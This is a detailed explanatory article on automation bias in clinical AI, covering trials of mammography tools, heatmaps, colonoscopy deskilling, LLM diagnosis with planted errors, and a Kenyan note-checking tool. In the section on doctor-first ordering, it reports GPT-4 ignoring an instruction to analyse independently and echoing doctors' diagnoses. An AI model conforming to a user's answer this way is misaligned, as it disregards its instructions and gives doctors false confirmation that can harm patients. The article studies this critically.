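### Cancers that the software did not mark

The mammogram experiment mostly produced commission errors. A breast-screening tool that marks suspicious areas can also cause omission errors when it leaves a cancer unmarked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a test of this by a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed.

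The readers detected a median of 71% of those cancers without the tool and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with the tool, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 without it.

False marks had a different effect. In 14 cases where the tool marked something harmless, readers' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. The tool displayed a suspicion score beside each mark. In one published example, three false marks had scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked the image fell from six to two, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

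The readers may also have become less willing to call anything cancer in the second round, which would have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The missing marks may therefore account for only part of the drop from 71% to 39%.

Chen's team recommends that manufacturers set their tools to miss fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. But more marks take longer to review. Readers spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

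### Why explanations did not rescue accuracy

Many image tools come with an explanation, usually a heatmap showing which parts of the image most influenced the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether heatmaps keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Clinicians read vignettes of patients in acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist.

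Each clinician first judged two vignettes without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six used a standard model and three used a model with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

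| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than the standard model raised it. The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2). They may have done nothing, or they may have undone more than half of the harm.

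A heatmap shows which parts of an image the model relied on, but not whether they support its diagnosis. Pneumonia and heart failure both change how the lungs look on an X-ray, so a model can highlight the same patch of lung for either diagnosis. A clinician who sees the highlight may take it as confirmation of whatever the model predicted. A highlighted bone would be a better warning, but only to someone who knows that models can infer a patient's age from the skeleton and use it as a shortcut.

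The heatmap may not accurately show how the model reached its prediction. Sánchez points out that most such explanations are approximations computed after the prediction. A small change to the image can alter them, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that producing explanations clinicians can understand will take discussion among experts from several disciplines.

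Heatmaps seem to add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Practice may also have contributed to the gains, because the surgeons went through the conditions in sequence.

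An explanation might work better if it makes a claim that the reader can check on the original image. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* tested this idea with chest X-rays that might show fluid around the lung. It reports that such explanations helped readers check the visual evidence. But every participant saw a given X-ray with the same advice, whether right or wrong, so readers may have examined some images more closely because those images were harder to interpret.

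### Colonoscopy before and after AI

All of these experiments measured what readers did while the tool was running, but a Polish study examined endoscopists' work when it was switched off. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

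AI that marks possible growths on the video raises this rate. Sánchez cites a randomized trial with 685 patients in which it rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly because endoscopists found more small adenomas. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a US Veterans Health Administration study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, in which the rate rose for endoscopists of every skill level.

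Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for deskilling at four centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the tool on or off by date, so endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the tool arrived, when staff were still getting used to it. The figure for procedures with AI comes from The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

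| | Before AI | After AI arrived, tool off | After AI arrived, tool on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after the tool arrived, and it fell for most of the 19 endoscopists. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

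If the fall is real, it also affects how to read trials of the tool. The detection rate with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than in unaided colonoscopies in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than the endoscopists' own rate before AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the control groups in earlier randomized trials may have been affected in the same way, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI.

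### Other explanations for the decline

The researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists to AI exposure and had no comparison centre without the tool, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed to the decline. The later patients were somewhat younger (median age 59, compared with 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas than women. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they grouped age only as under 60 or 60 and over. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

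The detection rate with the tool on was also surprisingly low. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points. A gain of that size would have taken these endoscopists from 28.4% to about 36%, but their rate with the tool was only 25.3%. Either they had become less careful even with the tool running, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

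The decline may matter less to patients than it appears, because the average number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. Endoscopists found cancer in six patients before and eight after, too few for a useful comparison.

Three months also seems a short time for people with decades of practice to lose an ability, so a change of habit is more plausible. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists who can count on the tool put less effort into scanning each frame and more into exposing the whole bowel wall. They recommend regular work with the tool switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. Another letter cites an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less across the screen when they had AI. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk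 and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

The main evidence against deskilling comes from a study at a Japanese hospital by Okumura and colleagues, described in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). They followed endoscopists for three years and analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists whose initial detection rate was at least 25% improved both with and without the tool, while those who started lower stayed about the same.

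Three years is a much better test of lasting skill than three months. But the team included developers of the AI system, and the study took place at a single centre. Endoscopists might have improved even more without AI, and only a comparison with similar colleagues who never used it could rule that out. The editorial attributes the Polish decline mainly to less experienced endoscopists, but everyone in that study had at least eight years of practice.

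The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) draws a more worrying conclusion from the Japanese data. Endoscopists working without AI found significantly more large adenomas, and they found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. Distraction could make them miss small, flat lesions, but an invasive cancer is usually hard to overlook, and it seems unlikely that AI would make experienced endoscopists miss half of them. More likely, higher-risk patients had their colonoscopies without AI for some reason that the matching did not capture. If so, that imbalance could also have raised the unaided detection rates that the editorial presents as reassuring.

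No study has yet repeated the Polish comparison with a proper control group. The evidence is good enough to justify monitoring endoscopists' unaided detection, but not to estimate how much it declines.

### Breast screening planned around the tool

The strongest evidence that image readers and AI can work well together comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each examination a risk score. Two radiologists read the examinations with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the others. The radiologists could also see the software's marks on suspicious areas.

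Sánchez summarises the results for 105,934 women, whom the investigators had randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Interval cancers are found between one screening and the next, and include cancers that the readers missed. If the radiologists had relied too heavily on low risk scores, interval cancers should have become more common. They were slightly less common with AI than with double reading, with a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading, but it does not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

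The extra detections are harder to interpret. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so many of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous cancers found early, and others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. Sensitivity doesn't show how many were of each kind. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises with every extra cancer found, including harmless ones. The trial measured neither overdiagnosis, which is the detection of such harmless cancers, nor deaths from breast cancer.

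These results are compatible with the Nottingham experiment, in which readers missed more of the cancers that the AI had missed. The researchers had filled the test set with difficult cases, and the tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers. If a tool missed only 10% of cancers, a 32-point drop in detection among those would lower overall sensitivity by about 3 points. Readers could make up for that by finding an additional 4% of the cancers that the tool marked.

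MASAI did not measure how often radiologists followed wrong scores or marks. It tested one AI system in one national programme, where two radiologists still read the examinations that the AI rated most suspicious. A clinic that bought the same software and had a single radiologist read every examination would save more time, but the trial did not test whether this would be safe.

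## Doctors diagnosing with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes more work than looking at a mammogram again, and a doctor may not bother if the text reads well.

Trials that simply give doctors a chatbot provide little evidence about how they handle wrong advice. In the GPT-4 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the model was mostly right, so doctors had few chances to be misled. To test how doctors respond to errors, researchers have to include wrong advice deliberately.

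### Errors in three of six cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of how errors in an LLM's recommendations affect doctors' diagnoses. Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran it in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 participants were registered doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. For each vignette, they could use conventional resources and open a recommendation from GPT-4o, a 2024 LLM. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the doctors and put errors into three of the six for the other half.

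The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify. These errors were therefore probably harder to spot than the extreme doses in the sepsis simulation. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

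The scoring gave credit for reasoning as well as the final answer. According to the plan registered in advance, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), doctors named three possible diagnoses for each case and listed the findings for and against each one. A plausible diagnosis earned one point, and the supporting and opposing findings earned up to two points each. Doctors then chose a leading diagnosis, for up to two points, and proposed next steps. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

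Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same kind of scoring scheme in the United States. Each case was worth up to 19 points: 15 for the three diagnoses and their evidence, two for the leading diagnosis and two for the next steps. Ms C's doctor, who treated her for pneumonia and missed a clot in her lung, could still have earned up to five points by listing a clot as a possibility and weighing the evidence for it. The doctor would have lost one or two points for the wrong leading diagnosis and up to two more for not ordering a scan.

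| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Score for the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The raw difference is one group's average minus the other's. The adjusted difference comes from a statistical model that estimates what the difference would have been if the groups had been alike in other respects. Random assignment makes groups similar on average, but with only 22 doctors in each, one group can easily end up with stronger doctors. If some doctors run out of time, one group may also complete more of the easy cases.

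Both adjustments in the table widened the gap between the groups, which suggests that the doctors who received wrong advice started with a slight advantage. If, for example, they would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others when everyone received the same advice, the errors must have lowered their scores by 14.0 points to leave them 11.6 points behind. In such a small trial, the adjustment can depend heavily on what the model includes, but the harm is substantial with or without it.

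### The loss on the altered cases

Both differences are averages over all six vignettes, although only three contained planted errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the altered ones was twice as large, at 23 percentage points before adjustment and 28 after it, or 4.4 to 5.3 points on the 19-point scale. Doctors could lose only four of those points on the leading diagnosis and next steps together, so the errors must also have lowered their scores for the list of diagnoses or the evidence they gave.

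The wrong advice probably did not affect all doctors equally. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, was 30.5 points in the group with errors and 19.7 in the other. If both groups scored alike on the unaltered cases, scores on the altered cases averaged about 62%, with a standard deviation of about 35 points. This spread suggests that some doctors caught the error or never saw it and did well, while others accepted it and did badly. Doctors who never opened a recommendation can't have been misled by it, so if 30% did not open the altered ones, the average loss among those who did was between 33 and 40 points.

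All the participants had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm. The training did not prevent the harm, just as instructions and training did not eliminate errors in the cockpit experiments.

### Whether the trial measured automation bias

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any inaccurate information would harm a doctor's reasoning, whatever its source. A mistaken referral letter may mislead a doctor in the same way, and nobody would call that automation bias. On this view, Qazi and colleagues measured the effect of misinformation and mislabelled it as automation bias.

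The objection is strong. Both groups in the trial received advice from GPT-4o. To show that doctors gave this advice extra weight because it was automated, the trial would have needed to compare it with advice from another source.

The trial also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the errors made doctors perform worse than they would have alone. If unaided doctors would have scored 60% on the altered cases, then correct advice raised the score to 85% and wrong advice left it about the same. The gap between the two groups would then reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice.

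*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial by the same team, in which 58 doctors with LLM training scored 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. If unaided doctors in the later trial would have scored that low, even the flawed recommendations may have helped, because they could still contain plausible diagnoses and correct findings that earn points. But the trials are hard to compare. Doctors given unaltered advice in the later trial scored 13.5 points higher than doctors using GPT-4o in the earlier one, perhaps because the cases were easier or because they didn't have to write their own prompts.

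A trial could settle the dispute by adding two groups, one that gets no advice and one that gets the same errors from a human colleague. The scores below are invented to show the results we would expect on the altered cases under each explanation.

| Advice | If misinformation harms whoever gives it | If doctors defer to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong, from a colleague | 45% | 55% |
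| Wrong, from ChatGPT | 45% | 45% |

Wrong advice from ChatGPT lowers doctors' scores by 15 points in both columns. In the middle column, wrong advice from a colleague lowers them by the same amount, so the machine has no special influence. In the last column, a colleague's wrong advice lowers them by only five points, so the other ten points of ChatGPT's effect come from the doctors' belief that a machine wrote the advice.

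The advice from ChatGPT and from the colleague would have to be worded identically, because ChatGPT may write more persuasively than most colleagues. Doctors would also need to know how often each source had been right. If they believed ChatGPT was right 90% of the time and the colleague 70%, giving ChatGPT more weight would be sensible. Adding two groups, one given correct advice from ChatGPT and the other given correct advice from a colleague, would show whether doctors who resist a colleague's errors also ignore a colleague's good advice.

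Doctors may accept a chatbot's wrong diagnosis because they trust machines too much, or because they find subtle errors hard to spot from any source. The patient is no better off in either case, but the remedies differ. Reminding doctors that chatbots make mistakes should help with the first problem, but it will do less for the second.

### Answers recorded before the advice

Researchers can get a baseline without a separate group by asking doctors to answer before they see the advice. They can then also count the right answers that doctors abandon after wrong advice, which is the measure Goddard preferred.

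Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries. Their tool, CORA, uses an LLM to search guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and cites what it finds. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources and could change their own answer. The researchers planted no errors, so any wrong advice came from CORA itself. The table is calculated from their counts.

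| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right before | Doctor right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |

Here, wrong advice did leave doctors worse off than they had been alone. In 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these the doctor gave up the right answer. Those 17 were only 2.3% of all decisions, less than the 6% to 11% in Goddard's thesis, partly because CORA was wrong just one time in eight.

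Doctors' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of decisions, so doctors would have scored higher by copying all its answers. The questions CORA got wrong were also harder for the doctors, which limits how well they can catch its errors.

The study shows that wrong advice from an LLM can do real harm, but it does not show that the same advice from a colleague would do less, so it only partly answers the objection.

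### A traffic light from three models

Software might flag errors that doctors can't easily spot. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 doctors trained in using AI. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six vignettes, and this time all of them received three recommendations with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. These doctors saw a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light beside each recommendation.

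Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the first trial, planted errors had lowered doctors' scores by 14.0 points. If the errors did as much harm here, the cues recovered about half of that loss, though the confidence interval runs from a tenth to nearly all of it. The doctors saw the benchmark accuracy and the light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The average also combines cases with right and wrong advice. The cues may have helped a lot when the advice was wrong while making doctors doubt some correct recommendations, as the uncertainty display did with pharmacists.

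According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry for the follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models are 100% confident.

Averaging the three models' confidence ratings can hide a low rating from one of them. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 85% and two of the ratings are 98%. The light then turns red only if the third rating is below 59%. If the third rating is 65%, the light stays orange, even though that rating is 20 points below the benchmark. Showing the lowest of the three ratings would reveal this, but it would also cause more false alarms.

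### When the models share an error

The light depends on at least one model giving a wrong recommendation a low rating. As with the staff checks in San Francisco, three ratings protect a patient only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Different companies' models probably share some mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text and can all pick up misconceptions that are common in it. In addition, one of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself. When a model rates its own recommendation, whatever led it to the wrong diagnosis may also make it confident in that diagnosis.

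The trial did not test this, because the researchers inserted the errors. GPT-5.1 was rating altered text, and it could give a low rating simply because it would have chosen a different diagnosis. It does not have this advantage when the error is its own. Testing how the light performs in practice would require collecting cases that GPT-5.1 gets wrong on its own and recording which colours the light shows.

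A shared error could leave doctors worse off than having no light at all. Suppose they catch half of all wrong recommendations without a light, 80% when the light warns them and 20% when it is green. If g is the share of wrong recommendations that get a green light, then:

share of errors caught = 0.8 × (1 − g) + 0.2 × g

If a tenth of the errors get a green light, doctors catch 74% of them. If half do, doctors catch 50%, the same as without the light, and if 70% do, they catch 38%. These rates are invented, but any cue has a break-even point if its warnings make doctors more careful and its reassurances make them less careful.

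The strict rule for green offers some protection, because even when the models share an error, one of them will often be slightly less than completely confident. But the rule will also turn most correct recommendations orange. A doctor who sees orange all day will probably come to treat it as normal, so a shared error marked orange won't stand out.

The CORA study suggests that doctors often abandon a correct answer when a source seems to support CORA's wrong one. Doctors judged whether each source supported CORA's answer. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no source seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Apparent support also helped doctors who had been wrong, who adopted CORA's right answer 77% of the time when a source seemed to support it and 34% of the time when none did.

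Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive sources at random. Doctors who found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the sources, despite instructions to judge the two separately. Some of the difference may therefore come from the answer rather than the citations. The counts are small, but a gap of 57 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

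### Doctor first or chatbot first

Hospitals can also choose when the doctor sees the advice. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Everett and colleagues compared two arrangements with 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's and comment on the differences. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis before forming their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then revised or kept their answers.

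The cases and scoring came from the trial by Goh and colleagues. The table shows the results alongside those of the two earlier trials that compared doctors with and without an LLM.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
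| Earlier trial in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | about 83% |

The doctors in Pakistan gained the most and had the most room to improve. AI alone still outscored them on average, but LUMS, the university behind the trial, reports that doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seems to have missed.

Everett and colleagues attribute their improvement over the 2024 trial to the design of the system, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both. But the doctors also differed, as 32% of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one. The 75% baseline also comes from the first answers of doctors who later saw the AI's opinion, so some of their improvement may come from looking at the case twice, which doctors without AI did not get to do.

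The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the AI-second group (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), in a trial designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the leading diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This was one of several comparisons, and the investigators call the whole study exploratory.

Seeing the AI's analysis first could well help when the AI is better than the doctor. Everett and colleagues suspect that doctors find the analysis more persuasive before they have completed their own. GPT-4 scored 12 points higher than unaided doctors on these cases, so moving towards its answers would usually raise doctors' scores, though it would lower them if the advice were wrong. The researchers didn't deliberately add errors to the AI's advice, so the trial can't show which order is safer when the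 AI is mistaken.

Asking doctors for their answer before showing them the AI's opinion reveals when that opinion makes the answer worse. In that group, the score for the leading diagnosis and next steps rose after the AI's opinion in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12. The same comparison cannot be made for the AI-first group, because nobody knows what those doctors would have answered alone. Hospitals also cannot rely on doctors to report the harm, because at least 96% in each group agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

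### A second opinion that copies the first

Asking the doctor first caused an unexpected problem. GPT-4 was told to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it did not reliably do so. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 29 cases from each group. All three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 48% of cases when it had received the doctor's answers, compared with 3% when it had not. Complete overlap on next steps was also more common when it had received them, at 52% compared with 24%.

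The sample covered only two vignettes, but the difference was large. A second opinion that agrees with the doctor is useful only if it could have disagreed. A chatbot that repeats the doctor's diagnoses may make a doctor who is wrong more certain.

Rewording the instruction may not fix this, since the original was already explicit. Software could send the model the case alone, save its analysis, and only then send the doctor's answers for comparison. The doctor would still answer first, and neither opinion could influence the other. Six doctors in the trial broke the protocol in at least some cases, for example by pasting in only the vignette. They may therefore have received a more independent opinion than the doctors who followed it.

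Even this arrangement assumes the case description is complete. Everett and colleagues gave every doctor the history, examination and test results ready to paste. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized trials of such tools have used written cases or similarly structured tasks. In a clinic, the doctor decides what to ask and what to type. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia may describe Ms C's breathlessness in detail and never mention the long flight, and the chatbot will then give its second opinion on a description that points to pneumonia.

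## A language model checking consultations in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and a year of supervised practice, and often have no senior doctor to ask. In January 2025, Penda gave half of its clinicians AI Consult, a tool that uses an LLM to check their notes during the consultation. Two large studies have since compared the patients of clinicians with and without the tool.

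Like the chatbots in the diagnosis trials, AI Consult can use only the information the clinician has typed. An earlier version, from 2024, gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The 2025 version runs automatically.

### When the tool reads the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software works. The electronic record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time the clinical officer finishes typing in a field and moves on, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, along with a summary of local guidelines and some examples. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

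| Colour | What the model found | What the clinical officer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | Nothing. A tick appears. |
| Yellow | A moderate concern | Nothing. A bell appears, and the officer can choose to open the message. |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | View a pop-up and acknowledge it before continuing. |

After acknowledging a red alert, the officer can change the plan or keep it. If the officer changes it, the model checks the notes again.

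Penda first tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The early prompt also produced too many red alerts about missing details of the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert.

A yellow message can also lead to a diagnosis. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought he had a cold, but a yellow message told her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says the advice is helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

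A green tick does not reliably mean that a visit was free of errors. In the 2025 study, independent physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the model's last response on treatment was green, compared with 54.0% for yellow and 68.1% for red. For tests, they found errors in about 30% of visits whatever the colour. An officer who takes a green tick to mean that nothing is wrong could therefore make an omission error, though the study did not measure how often this happened.

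### Fewer rated errors in 2025

Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians at each clinic to work with or without the tool, and 57 with it and 49 without it took part. For clinicians without the tool, the software still ran the checks but hid the results. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the raters and helped analyse the results.

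An international group of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, with a score of 1 or 2 counting as an error. After a one-month settling-in period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

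Two raters who read the same notes often disagreed about whether the notes contained an error, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29. Because the raters did not know who had the tool, this disagreement probably made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was. A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes, and the tool could change what officers wrote without changing the care they gave. Suppose two officers each see a child with a cough, listen to the chest, hear nothing wrong and send the child home without antibiotics. One writes "chest clear, breathing rate normal" because the tool asked for more detail, and the other writes only "cough". A rater can see that the first officer looked for pneumonia, and may mark the second one down, although both children received the same care.

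Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. When GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model rated the same kind of notes as the physicians, their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors, of 22% and 19%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because the clinicians had learned to write what an LLM checks for, after having one check their notes.

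Even a real treatment error may make no difference to a patient who would have recovered anyway. When telephoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could explain this difference, and about 60% of patients did not answer. Patients may also judge their care by whether they got medicine. Patients given inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%).

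Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and one patient died in each group. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the pop-ups did not yet appear reliably. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain died, and the hidden checks had also produced red alerts. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

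### Coaching clinicians to clear the red alerts

In the first month, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert in both groups, and the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians with the tool. Penda then appointed a colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and showed each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to about 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the group without the tool.

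The share of visits in which the model's first response was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, while it barely changed in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned from the tool, which would be the opposite of deskilling. They may be right, but clinicians could also have learned which phrases avoid a red response. Only a test of their decisions with the tool switched off could show which explanation is right.

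Penda's measure is an acceptance rate, so clearing a wrong alert raises it as much as clearing a right one. This kind of coaching does more good than harm if the red alerts are mostly right, but it also makes clinicians a weaker check on the wrong ones.

### Treatment failure in the randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether AI Consult benefited patients. The investigators randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know the assignments phoned patients after 3 and 14 days.

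The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning to a clinic with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the possible failures. They counted 102 among the 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 among the 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%).

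After adjustment, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). In the raw counts, the odds were about 8% higher with the tool (odds ratio about 1.08).

### How adjustment can reverse the result

The investigators' statistical model allowed for differences between clinics and between clinical officers. This matters because the two groups' patients were distributed very differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2% of the AI group and 13% of the other. If treatment failure is more likely at some clinics whoever treats the patients, the group with more patients at those clinics will have more failures.

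The invented numbers below produce the trial's raw rates from a tool that helps everywhere.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics with high-risk patients | 50 failures in 1,000 (5.0%) | 70 failures in 1,750 (4.0%) |
| Other clinics | 30 failures in 3,000 (1.0%) | 18 failures in 2,250 (0.8%) |
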